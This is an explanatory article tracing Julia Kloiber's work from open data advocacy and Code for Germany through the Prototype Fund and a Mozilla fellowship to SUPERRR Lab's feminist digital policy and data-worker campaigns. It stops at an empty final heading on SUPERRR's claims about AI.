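# Julia Kloiber's career: from open data and civic tech to SUPERRR Lab

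## Open data and Code for Germany: her work up to 2016

Julia Kloiber is an organiser in public interest technology and the managing director of SUPERRR Lab, a feminist non-profit in Berlin that she founded with Elisa Lindinger. According to the conference host PublicSpaces (*Julia Kloiber*), she also launched Code for Germany, a volunteer network, and the Prototype Fund, a public fund for open-source software.

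Public interest tech is technology that people build to serve society rather than mainly for profit. Civic tech is a narrower term for software built by or for citizens to improve public services, transparency or participation. FixMyStreet, a British site where residents report potholes and broken street lamps, is a standard example.

Much civic tech depends on open data. Baack (2013), in *Die Open-Data-Bewegung*, a master's thesis on the German movement, defines open government data as raw administrative data that anyone may access, use and pass on for any purpose. He counts GovTrack.us as an open data project, but not THOMAS, a website where people could read US congressional information from 1995 but could not obtain the records as a whole. In 2004 GovTrack.us extracted those records and offered them through a programming interface, which lets other software fetch data automatically.

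In a Projekt Zukunft interview from about 2016, *Julia Kloiber of Open Knowledge Foundation on open data*, Kloiber said that administrative data should be "open by default" unless they were personal or security-related. She said agencies could release personal data after anonymising them, as long as the published detail did not let anyone trace individuals. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, had feared that outsiders would misread its data or show passengers old timetables. Kloiber replied, without giving figures, that this had happened in very few cases and that the company benefited because others now built the specialised apps it would otherwise have had to develop.

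### What OKF Germany wanted

Kloiber made these arguments as an employee of Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland (OKF Germany), a Berlin non-profit founded in 2011 as the first foreign offshoot of a British foundation that began in Cambridge in 2004. When Baack interviewed OKF Germany's members in late 2012, the core team had ten people, most of them unpaid. The German parliament's Lobbyregister entry, *Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland e. V* (2022), still listed it in June 2026 as a registered association with charitable status.

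In its 2013 annual report (*Tätigkeitsbericht 2013*), Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland (OKF Germany) called Germany a developing country in open data. It complained that the new federal portal, GovData, mostly held data that people could already get elsewhere, under a German licence that did not match international standards. OKF Germany wanted recognised open licences and an action plan with firm dates for the promises Germany had made under the G8 Open Data Charter of June 2013. It also wanted Germany to join the Open Government Partnership, whose member states commit to transparency measures. The "developing country" label was campaign language, since Germany ranked twelfth among 70 countries in the foundation's own Open Data Census, with 610 of 1,000 points.

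Germany joined the partnership in 2016. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2017*, Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland still complained that not every ministry and agency published data in open formats.

### Design school, campaigns and a second degree

Kloiber came to this field from design. She took a bachelor's degree in information design at FH Joanneum, a university of applied sciences in Graz, Austria, according to an interview with her in the university's alumni magazine, *Bonbonniere* (2023). She told the magazine that she had wanted to learn how advertisers sell ideas and then use the same tools for causes such as social justice.

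After her degree, she helped a filmmaker finish editing a documentary about the punk writer Kathy Acker. That led to an internship in New York with the film's distributor, Women Make Movies. She then moved to Berlin and spent three years at PLATOON, where she mainly designed political campaigns for a large trade union that was pushing for a minimum wage.

*Julia Kloiber*, from the festival transmediale, describes the same period as freelance work in online marketing, campaign design and video production in New York and Berlin from 2005 to 2011. She was probably still a student at the start of it, so 2005 is doubtful as a starting date for full-time work. FH Joanneum lists her in the 2005 class, which almost certainly refers to the year she entered rather than the year she graduated, because the oldest class label is 2000, the year the institute opened.

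Her second degree is a master's in New Media and Digital Culture from Utrecht University. The degree is listed in the speaker list of a 2016 summit held by g0v (2016), a Taiwanese civic tech community, and matches what she told the alumni magazine. In Utrecht she became interested in internet policy, free knowledge and how digital tools could make information easier for citizens to reach. According to transmediale, she was also active in Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights association, though the festival gives no position or dates.

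The date of her move to OKF Germany also needs a small correction. g0v lists her as a project lead there "since 2013", but she led a project that began in 2012. These can both be true, because OKF Germany says nearly all its work in 2011 and 2012 was voluntary, and its 2013 staff list includes Kloiber as a full-time project manager on a public-sector pay grade.

### Stadt Land Code and the TED talk

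That 2012 project was Stadt Land Code, an incubator for civic tech. In its launch post, *Stadt Land Code*, the parent Open Knowledge Foundation justified the project by explaining that Britain and the United States already had useful citizen apps while Germany had few. Developers sent in ideas, and the teams with the best ones received seed money and an invitation to a camp in Berlin. The parent foundation provided the whole budget of €18,000.

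Stadt Land Code was part of a change in OKF Germany's methods. The organisation had spent 2011 and 2012 trying to persuade officials through meetings and pilot projects, and in 2013 it turned to getting people to use existing data. Kloiber ran several of the resulting events. At Energy Hack, in June 2013, developers worked with data from the Berlin electricity grid. The grid operator and other sponsors provided the budget of €27,343. Another series, Apps & the City, dealt with public transport.

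About a decade after Apps & the City, Kloiber told FH Joanneum that the event was decisive in making Berlin the first German city to open its transport data, and that it taught her how a small organisation can influence politics. Her recollection is imprecise in places, as she also placed the event before Google Maps, which had existed since 2005.

She made the argument to a general audience in her TED talk, "Let's build better digital tools for our cities!" Her example was a Berlin vote on plans for the former Tempelhof airport, where the proposals were hard to compare. A programmer turned them into a simple graphic, which led to an informed vote, according to the talk's official summary (reproduced in *3 videos from the civic tech space*, Yamazaki, 2014). Kloiber concluded that governments should release their data so that programmers can make it understandable to the public.

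The example is good, but the summary exaggerates it. In the summary, Berlin looks for a way to explain the plans. In Code for Germany's *2014 Annual Report* (2014), a volunteer named Stefan saw the opportunity himself, and a local newspaper helped him build a three-dimensional view of the plans and published it before the referendum. The organisers reported a lot of publicity and a very positive response, but that doesn't show what voters understood.

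### How Code for Germany worked

By then Kloiber was running a larger programme. Hackathons, short events where programmers build prototypes together, had brought skilled people together, but they tended to lose contact afterwards. Open Knowledge Foundation Germany explained in its programme profile that participants needed to connect in their own towns for the work to have a lasting effect.

The model came from Code for America, a US non-profit whose three main parts were local volunteer groups called Brigades, fellowships, and an incubator for new companies. OKF Germany, with Kloiber as project lead, planned to begin with the volunteer groups in five to ten cities, on a budget of €130,000 from Google, partners and sponsors. That was a large commitment for an association whose income in 2013 was €313,883.

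Code for Germany started in February 2014 with groups in eight cities, called Open Knowledge Labs, or OK Labs. Designers, developers, journalists and other residents met regularly to build software for their city. On its archived information page, Code for Germany described the labs as independent groups, each with one or more leads who organised meetings and kept in touch with the wider network. The central team in Berlin connected the labs and helped them talk to officials and the press.

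The labs' dealings with city governments varied. A transparency law required Hamburg to open its public datasets from autumn 2014, so the lab there could expect plenty of data. In Heilbronn, volunteers worked with the administration to get local drinking-water data released, then built an app that showed residents what was in their tap water. A local newspaper ran a campaign around the app. Code for Germany called it a "door opener" for conversations with officials who did not yet see the point of civic tech.

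In Stuttgart, where particulate pollution regularly exceeded the European limit, the lab's volunteers built their own sensors that uploaded readings automatically, according to Code for Germany's *Year in Review 2015* (2015). The Munich lab took council papers from the city's clumsy website and made them searchable, with email alerts.

In Ulm, nursery places were scarce and parents had to act fast. A student group that had worked on open data for a couple of years joined the network and obtained nursery data from the city, whose mayor was sympathetic. The volunteers used it to build a map called Kleiner Spatz ("little sparrow"), where parents could find free places and contact details. They updated the map once a month, but a free place might be gone within days, so they also asked the city for a programming interface that would keep it current. Talks were still under way at the end of 2014.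 By then, labs in Hamburg and Dresden had begun adapting the project for their own cities. Code for Germany did not report how many parents used the map.

Sources differ on who founded Code for Germany. Superrr Lab's *Julia Kloiber* describes her as the founder, while Code for Germany listed her as a co-founder. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Code for Germany* (2021), credits Kloiber and Geraldine de Bastion. The credit to de Bastion looks like a mistake, since Code for Germany's page lists her as an adviser and as co-founder of a different organisation, Konnektiv. "Co-founder" is the safest title for Kloiber because the 2013 plan already included three colleagues on the project team.

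### The numbers

After one year, OKF Germany reported growth from 8 cities to 20, with 300 volunteers and more than 15,000 hours of work. Global Diplomacy Lab's later biography, *Julia Kloiber*, gives the highest membership figures, with 34 labs, more than 500 members and 256 projects. The page is undated but mentions SUPERRR, so it must be from 2019 or later, though its figures may be older. The table adds the counts in between, including the organisers' count from the public launch in July 2014, published in *Code for Germany project launches*.

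| Date | Labs or cities | Volunteers | Hours of work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | 8 cities | not given | not given | Code for Germany |
| July 2014 | 14 labs | over 150 | over 4,000 | *Code for Germany project launches* |
| End of 2014 | 13 labs | over 200 | over 5,000 or over 10,000 | Code for Germany |
| About February 2015 | 20 cities | 300 | over 15,000 | OKF Germany |
| End of 2015 | 25 labs | over 300 | over 50,000 | Code for Germany |
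| May 2016 | 24 labs | over 350 | not given | g0v |
| 2019 or later | 34 labs | over 500 | not given | Global Diplomacy Lab |

The lab counts are fairly consistent. The hours are less reliable, because the organisers published totals without a method, and the 2014 annual report has two different totals on the same page. The jump during 2015 is at least possible. If 300 people shared the additional 35,000 hours, each would have given about 117 hours over ten months, or under three hours a week.

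### What happens to the apps afterwards

The usual objection to volunteer civic tech is that the apps do not last. Someone has to update the data and fix the code after the launch, and volunteers who move away or lose interest have no duty to do either. In 2013, OKF Germany admitted that some of its own old projects were dormant, and it planned to drop them and run fewer. It said one cause was that funders paid for projects but never for the organisation itself, so community work was done by unpaid people or not at all. Code for Germany had a similar problem. On a page inviting officials to take part, it described its budget as limited and dependent on donations.

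The organisers had partial solutions to the problem of maintaining projects. Labs that met all year could look after a project for longer than a weekend event could, and open code let other cities adopt an idea, as Hamburg and Dresden did with the nursery map. Code for Germany also planned an incubator in Berlin in 2015 to turn the most promising apps into businesses. Kloiber's later Prototype Fund put public money into the early stage of such work, though a prototype grant does not pay for years of maintenance either.

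Others have argued that an abandoned app can still have been worth building. Aarhus University's entry on the international network Code for All cites *Failed yet successful*, a 2023 conference paper by Andrea Hamm and colleagues on civic tech initiatives that had ended. The Heilbronn water app fits that view, since part of its value lay in the conversations it started with officials. But there is little evidence that city governments changed, and the argument depends on it. *Public-civic collaborations on Open Data*, from the University of Konstanz, described the effect of such collaborations on German administrations as largely unexplored. The city of Bonn, on its Smart City Bonn site, does credit the network as a key driver of the local labs and workshops that appeared in many places after 2014, but that is an effect on where volunteers meet, which is easier to see than an effect on how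 an administration works.

The digital policy alliance F5 gives a more recent reply in *Unterstützung einer Digitalen Ehrenamts in der Engagementstrategie* (2024), an entry in the parliamentary Lobbyregister. It argues that digital volunteers get less recognition and political support than traditional ones, and asks the government to fund training, including help with preventing burnout.

The network has continued since Kloiber left OKF Germany, but it is smaller than at its peak. Her later biography mentions 34 labs, while Aarhus University gives a figure of around 20 regional groups on a page whose newest references date from 2023. Volunteers still meet online and in cities such as Leipzig and Heilbronn. In December 2025 they had their own area at the Chaos Communication Congress, the annual German hacker gathering, according to the Chaos Computer Club's listing, *Code for Germany*.

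## The Prototype Fund and the Mozilla fellowship, 2016 to 2019

Most non-profit software in Germany depended on volunteers like those in Code for Germany, and their projects had trouble getting grants. When the Prototype Fund (2016) announced its launch on 1 August 2016, it said it wanted to close this gap. *Funding for Future*, the fund's April 2022 handbook, explains that programmes at the time mostly served companies, cultural institutions and research bodies, and required complicated paperwork. They did not suit freelance programmers who had a good idea but no institution behind them. The organisers modelled the fund on a programme of the same name at the Knight Foundation, a US philanthropy.

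The federal research ministry provided €1.2 million for four rounds over three years, enough for 40 grants at the maximum of €30,000 each.

### From application to prototype

At first only self-employed and independent people living in Germany could apply, according to Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2016*. The organisers opened the programme to small teams after the first round because many applicants preferred to work together.

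The first call ran for two months. Applicants answered seven simple questions about their idea in an online form, and did not have to send a detailed budget or anything by post. A jury of people from technical and social science fields judged how well each idea fitted the fund's themes, how new and feasible it was, how many people it would benefit and whether it could last. The ministry was also involved in the selection. In the fifteenth round, for example, the selection followed an outside review and needed the ministry's agreement, according to the round's final report, *Software Sprint (Prototype Fund)*, which uses the programme's official name, "Software Sprint". Only the chosen applicants had to write a full funding application, and staff held a workshop to help them.

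Grantees then had six months to build a prototype, and presented their work in public at the end. The fund offered them coaching in interface design, security, project management and starting a business. They had to publish the code under an open-source licence so that anyone could check, reuse or adapt it. The organisers did not require a finished product, because they wanted people to be able to test an idea and fail.

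The whole cycle lasted much longer than the grant period. Round 11 opened for applications in August 2021 and ended with the public presentations in August 2022, according to the Prototype Fund's *Evaluationsbericht Förderrunde 11*.

The ministry paid for the programme, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) administered the grants on its behalf. At OKF Germany, three to five employees ran the calls, supported the grantees and studied how the programme worked. A ministry grant funded OKF Germany's work from May 2016 to April 2025, according to the record of the final report by Leu and Kreil (2025), *Software Sprint "Prototype Fund"*. OKF Germany's 2016 report lists €992,551 from the ministry for the fund, which probably covered several years, and €35,542 from the Federal Agency for Civic Education for Code for Germany.

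### One project: FixMyBerlin

The first round drew 479 applications, of which about one in 30 succeeded. OKF Germany reported at the end of 2016 that it had selected 17 projects, but the Prototype Fund's 2018 review of the round, *Zwischenbericht in 7 Grafiken*, counts 16, so one probably dropped out. The winners included FixMyBerlin, a website about cycling infrastructure in Berlin, and the Syrian Archive, which set out to build tools for preserving and verifying footage of human rights violations.

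FixMyBerlin could receive up to €30,000. Grants in the first two rounds averaged between €24,000 and €28,000, according to the Prototype Fund's *Evaluation*, a set of statistics that the staff last revised in September 2026. Grantees in those rounds had to cover 40 percent of their costs themselves, a lot for people who had been working for free. After the second round, the organisers cut this share to 5 percent and raised the maximum grant to €47,500. Both maximums imply a total project budget of €50,000, so the ministry was paying a larger share of the same budget.

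FixMyBerlin's developers built their prototype in 2017. The project lasted because it found a business model in which customers pay for further development to suit their needs.

### Who founded the fund and who ran it

Kloiber's biographies also differ on her role at the Prototype Fund. SUPERRR, in its own profile of her, and the Israeli festival Utopia credit her with founding the fund, while the Heinrich Böll Foundation and Mozilla (2018) call her a co-founder. The launch announcement lists her as project lead. OKF Germany's 2016 report lists her on a team with Fiona Krakenbürger, Eileen Wagner and Cosmin Cabulea, so "co-founder and first project lead" is the best description.

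Elisa Lindinger, who was not on that first team, was running the fund by 2018, according to her speaker profile for that year's re:publica, a digital conference in Berlin (re:publica's *Elisa Lindinger*). Superrr Lab's *Elisa Lindinger* gives her title as director. She most likely took over from Kloiber, who had become a Mozilla fellow by then.

The dates when Kloiber and Lindinger left the fund are unclear. A November 2018 review of the first round, by Lindinger and Katharina Meyer, still listed Kloiber on the team, and she probably left soon afterwards. re:publica later updated Lindinger's profile to describe her as a co-founder of SUPERRR who had previously led the fund, so she stopped being director in 2019 or later. She was still part of OKF Germany at that point.

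### How many projects survived

A year after the first round ended, all 16 projects still existed and three quarters were in regular operation, but only 12 gave detailed answers. Of those 12, one was complete and 11 were continuing. Five of the 11 relied on unpaid work, three had found further funding, and three got by on donations or small contracts. The reviewers concluded that six months had left the teams hardly any time to plan for what came next.

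Later figures are less encouraging. In February 2025, OKF Germany checked 305 projects from the first 14 rounds that had published their code on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Only 36 percent had received new code in the previous six months. This figure is best read as a rough minimum for the share of projects that survived, since a finished tool may not need changes and some teams had moved their work elsewhere. It also doesn't measure how many people use the software.

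Technopolis Group's outside evaluation, *Evaluation der Fördermaßnahme "Software-Sprint"* (2023), similarly found that the fund had succeeded in promoting open-source software for the common good and in reaching people who did not normally get public grants. It also found that the fund could do more to keep the software in use and to connect developers with the people they were building for.

The most common criticism of the fund is that short grants pay people to write new software but not to maintain it. Its staff largely accept this. They wrote in the handbook that the programme could not provide long-term support, and that teams would need another grant, a volunteer community, a business model or a partner such as a university. They added that it was hard to prepare a team for any of these in so short a time.

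The case for the fund is that much of the software would not exist without it. In Technopolis's survey, 55 percent of grantees said they would not have built their project without the money, though grantees have an obvious reason to say so. Of those whose earlier ideas the fund had rejected, 60 percent did not pursue them, which is better evidence because it describes what people did. Two of the fund's employees made the general case for small early grants in *Small seeds: why funding new ideas matters* (2025), a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels.

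Some of Kloiber's former colleagues went on to work on maintenance directly. Fiona Krakenbürger and Adriana Groh, who had both been on the Prototype Fund team, started the Sovereign Tech Fund with others around OKF Germany, according to *Strengthening Digital Sovereignty* by SPRIND, the federal innovation agency that supported the fund. The fund launched in October 2022 and chose its first projects by how widely people used them, how critical they were to digital infrastructure and how badly they lacked maintenance (BMWK's *The Sovereign Tech Fund launches funding* (2022)). It helps with software that many other programs depend on, so small civic tech projects such as a nursery map or a cycling website are unlikely to qualify and still have the same maintenance problem.

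### Larger grants from 2024

The fund grew far beyond its original plan. In the 2022 handbook, the organisers expected to run 16 rounds and pay out about €18 million by 2025. At the end of 2024, the ministry relaunched the programme with larger grants and yearly intakes called Classes.

| Intake | Maximum basic grant | Basic funding period | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | €30,000 | 6 months | about 10 a round planned |
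| Rounds 3 to 16 | €47,500 | 6 months | about 25 a round |
| Classes 01 and 02 | €47,500 for individuals, €95,000 for teams | 6 months | up to 30 a year |
| Class 03 | €47,500 for individuals, €95,000 for teams | 6 months | up to 50 a year |

Some projects can now add a second stage of four months, which raises the maximum grant to €79,150 for an individual and €158,300 for a team. The average grant in Class 01 was €78,758, well above the €41,000 to €46,000 that was usual in rounds 3 to 16. NRW.BANK, a state development bank that lists funding programmes, gives slightly higher ceilings of €50,000 and €100,000 for the basic grant. The difference is almost certainly the 5 percent that grantees contribute.

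The second stage partly addresses the complaint that six months was too short, though ten months is still not maintenance funding. The relaunch also disadvantaged civic tech, the kind of work Kloiber had started with. More than half of the applications in the first 16 rounds were for civic tech, but from 2024 the fund concentrated on data security and software infrastructure. In 2026 it moved these two themes into a track called Innovation and added two others, Resilience and Up and Coming.

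By September 2026 the fund had supported 435 projects, including those in a special round during the coronavirus pandemic, and paid out around €18 million. About 8 percent of applications had succeeded. The deadline for Class 03 was 30 November 2026, and NRW.BANK lists one more deadline, a year later. The agency VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik now handles the applications, under funding rules valid until June 2029.

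The fund has been better at reaching newcomers to public funding than at reaching women. In the surveys, 81 percent of applicants had little or no experience with public grants. But of the 479 applicants in the first round, 437 were men and 32 were women. Across the first 16 rounds, 74 percent of the grantees who answered the surveys were men. Berlin was also over-represented, with 49 percent of grantees.

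### The Mozilla fellowship

Kloiber next became a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the US non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla pays fellows to spend about a year on research, products or campaigns for a healthier internet. When it announced the group starting on 1 September 2018, it already listed Kloiber among its current fellows, so she must have started earlier. A biography from the German media art organisation Werkleitz gives the dates of her fellowship as 2018 to 2019.

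Her subject was emerging technologies and their influence on society. According to Mozilla's announcement, she was researching how people should shape technologies and policies to deal with future challenges. She planned to run campaigns, work on technology and "develop new narratives". She had also started Superrr, then an international community of women, because she was frustrated with the lack of diversity in tech, according to the same announcement.

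### Ding and the turn to the future

The best-documented result of the fellowship is the second issue of *Ding*, a magazine about the internet whose name is German for "thing". The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the issue, and the University of Dundee's art college published it in early 2019. Kloiber was editor in chief. Michelle Thorne of Mozilla and Jon Rogers, a Dundee academic and Mozilla fellow, had developed the magazine's concept. *Ding Magazine*, by the designers Rainbow Unicorn, confirms that Kloiber curated the issue as part of her fellowship.

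Rogers, Kloiber and Thorne's *Ding 2* (2019) had the theme "Futures". Kloiber's opening letter began, "This is the golden age of pessimism. And we're tired of it." She argued that dystopian stories could become self-fulfilling, and that exploring positive scenarios could make better futures more likely. At OKF Germany she had wanted governments to release data and programmers to build useful things with it, but now she was asking what kind of society the technology should serve.

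Her argument is plausible, since people rarely work towards something they cannot imagine. But she gave no evidence that hopeful stories change what governments or companies do, and warnings can also prompt people to act. Some of the 11 contributions were gloomier than her letter. Ingrid Burrington, a writer on internet infrastructure, compared the way humans have remade the Earth with science-fiction plans to make Mars habitable, and was unsure whether it was too late to change course.

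The artist Luiza Prado wrote about Augusta Savage, a Black American sculptor who often worked in plaster because she could not afford to cast her pieces in bronze. Savage made a large sculpture for the 1939 World's Fair in New York, but had no money to cast it or space to store it, and it did not survive the exhibition. Prado used the case to show that poverty and racism affect whose work reaches the future. The question of who gets to shape the future is close to the feminist digital policy that Kloiber later pursued at SUPERRR.

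Kloiber also led the third issue, which SUPERRR and the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, produced in 2020. She was one of its six curators and hosted the accompanying online panel, and Katharine Waters edited the issue (Thorne, 2020, *About the future in times of crisis*). A fourth issue followed in 2021.

### Ashoka, the Global Diplomacy Lab and an outdated title

Kloiber also had roles at two international networks. Her profile for re:publica 2019 lists her as a partner at Ashoka Germany, the German branch of an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, and as a member of the Global Diplomacy Lab, which looks for new approaches to diplomacy. Both roles therefore probably began by 2019, but re:publica changed Lindinger's old profile, so the year of a conference does not firmly date the text. Kloiber's 2022 profile still lists the Global Diplomacy Lab but not Ashoka.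 Undated biographies from the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Goethe-Institut do list the Ashoka partnership, so it is unclear when that ended.

The dated evidence supports a Mozilla fellowship from 2018 to 2019, so "former Mozilla fellow" is Kloiber's accurate title today. SUPERRR's website still presents her as a current fellow, as did re:publica in 2022, in a text largely unchanged from 2019. The Goethe-Institut calls her a "Senior Fellow", a rank that Mozilla did not use in its 2018 announcement.

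## SUPERRR Lab since 2019: purpose, projects and money

In 2019, around the end of her Mozilla fellowship, Kloiber founded SUPERRR Lab with Elisa Lindinger. The lab took its name from Superrr, the community of women in tech that Kloiber had started. The community continued as a loose network and opened to trans men and non-binary people.

Asked about its motives, SUPERRR told Winchell (2023), in *Rebooting*, that it filled a gap in the civil society debate on technology because it wanted to describe fairer futures as well as question the status quo. Kloiber had made a similar argument in *Ding*. SUPERRR also saw room in the technology sector for organisations with an intersectional feminist outlook, one that considers how sexism, racism, class and other disadvantages combine.

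SUPERRR is a gGmbH, a limited company with charitable status. Shareholders own it and managing directors run it, but it must spend its money on its charitable purposes and cannot pay out profits. Its activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2025*, lists those purposes as research, education, civic engagement, and consumer advice and protection. A company is simpler for two founders to run than a membership association like OKF Germany, but it has no members who could vote them out.

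### What SUPERRR means by "feminist"

"For us, a feminist approach means reducing injustices and redistributing power," Lindinger said in BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Elisa Lindinger, Co-Founder SUPERRR Lab*, an interview for the German development ministry. SUPERRR Lab's *Feminist Tech Policy* applies this to legislation, arguing that digital policy is a form of social policy, so politicians should pay most attention to the groups digitisation harms most.

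SUPERRR also wrote 12 Feminist Tech Principles with activists, educators, technologists and designers. Some are very general, such as the first, which connects climate action, colonial structures and social equity, and raises the question of what a technology is meant to optimise. Others are practical, such as the tenth, on designing for informed consent. SUPERRR also questions whether creating something new is always necessary, and wants people to value maintenance more. This was a change of emphasis for Kloiber, whose earlier programmes had produced a lot of new software and then struggled to maintain it.

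The label "feminist digital policy" covers both colonialism and consent forms, which is arguably too broad to guide a minister's decisions. SUPERRR partly concedes this. It began a dedicated project on the subject in 2022 and set up a website of case studies, because it thought people still lacked a basic understanding of the term. It also attached a framework to its 2023 submission to the United Nations, *Future-proofing the Digital Transformation*.

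SUPERRR shares the idea with others. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Exploring intersections* lists SUPERRR's work alongside other feminist writing on the internet, and notes that Germany's digital strategy mentions feminist digital policy. NETTZ (2023), a German network against online hate, cited the principles in its comments on a planned law against digital violence. These references show that the vocabulary has spread, although mentioning feminist digital policy in a strategy does not change the law.

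### The response on digital violence

That planned law is the best test of whether the approach leads to different demands. In April 2023 the federal justice ministry published a paper on making it easier for victims of online abuse to enforce their rights. One of its main proposals was to help them find out who was behind an account, for example through the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. SUPERRR had been working with the ministry since autumn 2021 on the design of digital public spaces, but rejected this proposal.

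In its response, SUPERRR Lab (2023) complained that the ministry had not defined digital violence. It distinguished abuse on platforms, such as threats or publishing someone's private details, from abuse through devices, such as installing spyware on a partner's phone or filming them secretly. The ministry's paper covered only part of the first kind, but its wording was so broad that a restaurant might be able to use the law against customers who left bad reviews.

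SUPERRR then asked whom the IP address would help. The address leads to the holder of the internet contract, who may not have written the message. On public Wi-Fi it hardly identifies anyone, and people can easily hide it. In domestic abuse cases, the victim usually knows who the perpetrator is, because it is a partner, former partner or relative. A woman whose former partner is tracking her phone with spyware gains nothing from his IP address, but an advice centre could help her find and remove the spyware.

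SUPERRR therefore asked for lasting funding for women's shelters and advice centres, beyond short project grants. It argued that these organisations were better than the police at reaching people who face discrimination. It also wanted more research and a strategy shared by several ministries. It feared that extending disclosure to messenger services could be a step towards storing everyone's communications data.

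Its main statistic is weaker than the rest of the argument. In 2021, investigators could not identify the connection in about 3.5 percent of criminally relevant reports of documented sexual violence against children because the IP address was no longer on record. This suggests that missing addresses rarely stop the police, and it is a good argument against compulsory storage. But it doesn't show that disclosure is useless to victims of online abuse, and SUPERRR acknowledged that it knew of no comprehensive studies on the offences in the ministry's paper.

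Other organisations that also started from victims' needs disagreed with SUPERRR about the remedy. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2023), a civil rights organisation of which SUPERRR is now a member, thought the ministry was right to give victims the tools to enforce their own rights, although it also wanted to protect anonymous speech. In its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten für ein Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt* (2023), HateAid stressed that attackers try to drive women, Jews, LGBTQIA+ people and other groups out of public debate, and demanded effective enforcement for everyone. SUPERRR's case is strongest for violence between people who know each other, while HateAid's is strongest for organised attacks by strangers.

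The ministry still pursued disclosure in its 2026 draft law, which combined a right to information with court-ordered account blocks and changes to criminal law. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes gegen digitale Gewalt (GgdG-E)* welcomed the package as a response to real gaps in enforcement. The women lawyers' association Deutscher Juristinnenbund (2026) objected, much as SUPERRR had, that the draft concentrated on identifying and pursuing individual perpetrators when victims also needed quick, accessible protection from further abuse. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), a computing society, supported the law's aim but warned that technical measures against digital violence could also drive people offline.

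### Fellowships, Muslim Futures and consumer rights

SUPERRR has also funded individuals, through the New New Fellowship and the Feminist Tech Fellowship, to explore different ideas of what technology could be for. Its project Muslim Futures ended in 2025 with a magazine, *Weaving Dreams Beyond Times And Spaces*, which is on *Ding*'s website. That year a guest fellow, Salih Gürkan Çakar, published a toolkit of exercises for imagining political change. In one workshop on the subject, participants invented screenshots from future smartphones.

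The work on digital violence continued with a meeting of 55 people from across Europe, including specialists in platform regulation and staff from women's shelters and hotlines. Afterwards, SUPERRR gave some of them small grants to carry out their ideas.

SUPERRR calls consumer protection online "digital fairness". Three discussion events in 2025 dealt with manipulative design, advertising and market practices, and the overlap between consumer law and anti-discrimination law. SUPERRR also produced a brochure for policymakers and a booklet for consumers about their rights. It counts both as work from 2025, but only presented them on its website in February 2026.

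SUPERRR wrote a position paper on age verification with children's rights, child protection and digital rights organisations, and took part in the consultation on the European Union's guidelines for protecting minors online. It also gave a talk on age verification with the German child protection association, Deutscher Kinderschutzbund. The partnership is useful because keeping children away from harmful content can conflict with letting people use the internet without proving who they are. In March 2026 SUPERRR published an article on proposals to ban young people from social media.

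The activity report is mostly a list of events and publications, and it gives little evidence of what participants or politicians did differently afterwards.

### Data work and the TikTok strike

SUPERRR works with data workers, who do the human labour behind platforms and AI systems, such as labelling images for self-driving cars or removing violent videos from social media. In June 2023 the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, invited Kloiber and the content moderators Cengiz Haksöz and Daniel Motaung to discuss moderators' working conditions, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 40. Sitzung* (2023).

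In August 2024, workers from Kenya and Germany met in Nairobi and agreed on joint demands. SUPERRR presented these in January 2025 at a meeting with politicians and researchers that it organised with the Kenyan group Siasa Place and GIZ, Germany's development agency. The Kenyan labeller Joan Kinyua announced a new organisation there, the Data Labelers Association. *Data Work*, a review of the year by the SUPERRR fellow Melake, lists low wages, outsourcing, poor health protection and lack of recognition as problems in both countries.

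Later in 2025, TikTok announced plans to close its Berlin trust and safety department, which removed harmful content, and cut about 150 jobs. In July the staff held what heise online's *Berlin* described as the first strike at a social network in Germany. The union ver.di led the dispute, and TikTok refused to negotiate a collective agreement, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*. SUPERRR supported the workers and explained their case in the media. Kloiber called them "the frontline defense of democratic discourse online".

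Melake wrote that ver.di and TikTok had reached an agreement by the end of the year. The moderators still lost their jobs, according to *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern* (Zerr, Meiser and colleagues, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from the left-wing party Die Linke. During the strike, Wahmkow and Kerr (2025) reported in *Germany* that TikTok had said it would use both AI and contract workers. Melake was therefore only partly right to argue that talk of AI replacing the moderators was misleading because the work would probably go to cheaper outsourced staff.

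In September 2025 SUPERRR and the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own industry, held a two-day gathering in Berlin. The host, a research institute called the Weizenbaum-Institut (2025), listed it on its event page as "Data Workers Unite! A Transnational Assembly". The workers first met among themselves, then spent two hours in a private meeting with members of parliament. The second day ended with a public lecture and a panel of four data workers.

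One idea from the workshops was a recognised vocational qualification. Many data workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so they cannot prove to a new employer what they have done. Kloiber explained this problem to the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 April 2026. She said that the work should not mentally destroy the people who protect the digital space, and criticised rich companies for outsourcing it. Someone at the session also called for data work to become a recognised trade. In July Die Linke included that demand among 28 questions to the government. This is reasonable evidence that the gatherings helped get the workers' concerns into parliament, but the government only has to answer an opposition party's questions, not act on them.

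Outside sources support SUPERRR's description of the industry. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediary companies for data work, several of which faced accusations of paying below the minimum wage or obstructing unions. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou et al., 2025) also described precarious conditions, but some of the researchers belonged to the African Content Moderators Union. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) drew on consultations in Africa and Asia, though GIZ had been SUPERRR's partner.

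The scale of the problem is much less certain. Die Linke cited a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million people, but that comes from a study of online gig work, most of which is probably not data work. The party also had to ask the government how many data workers there are in Germany.

### What SUPERRR claims about AI

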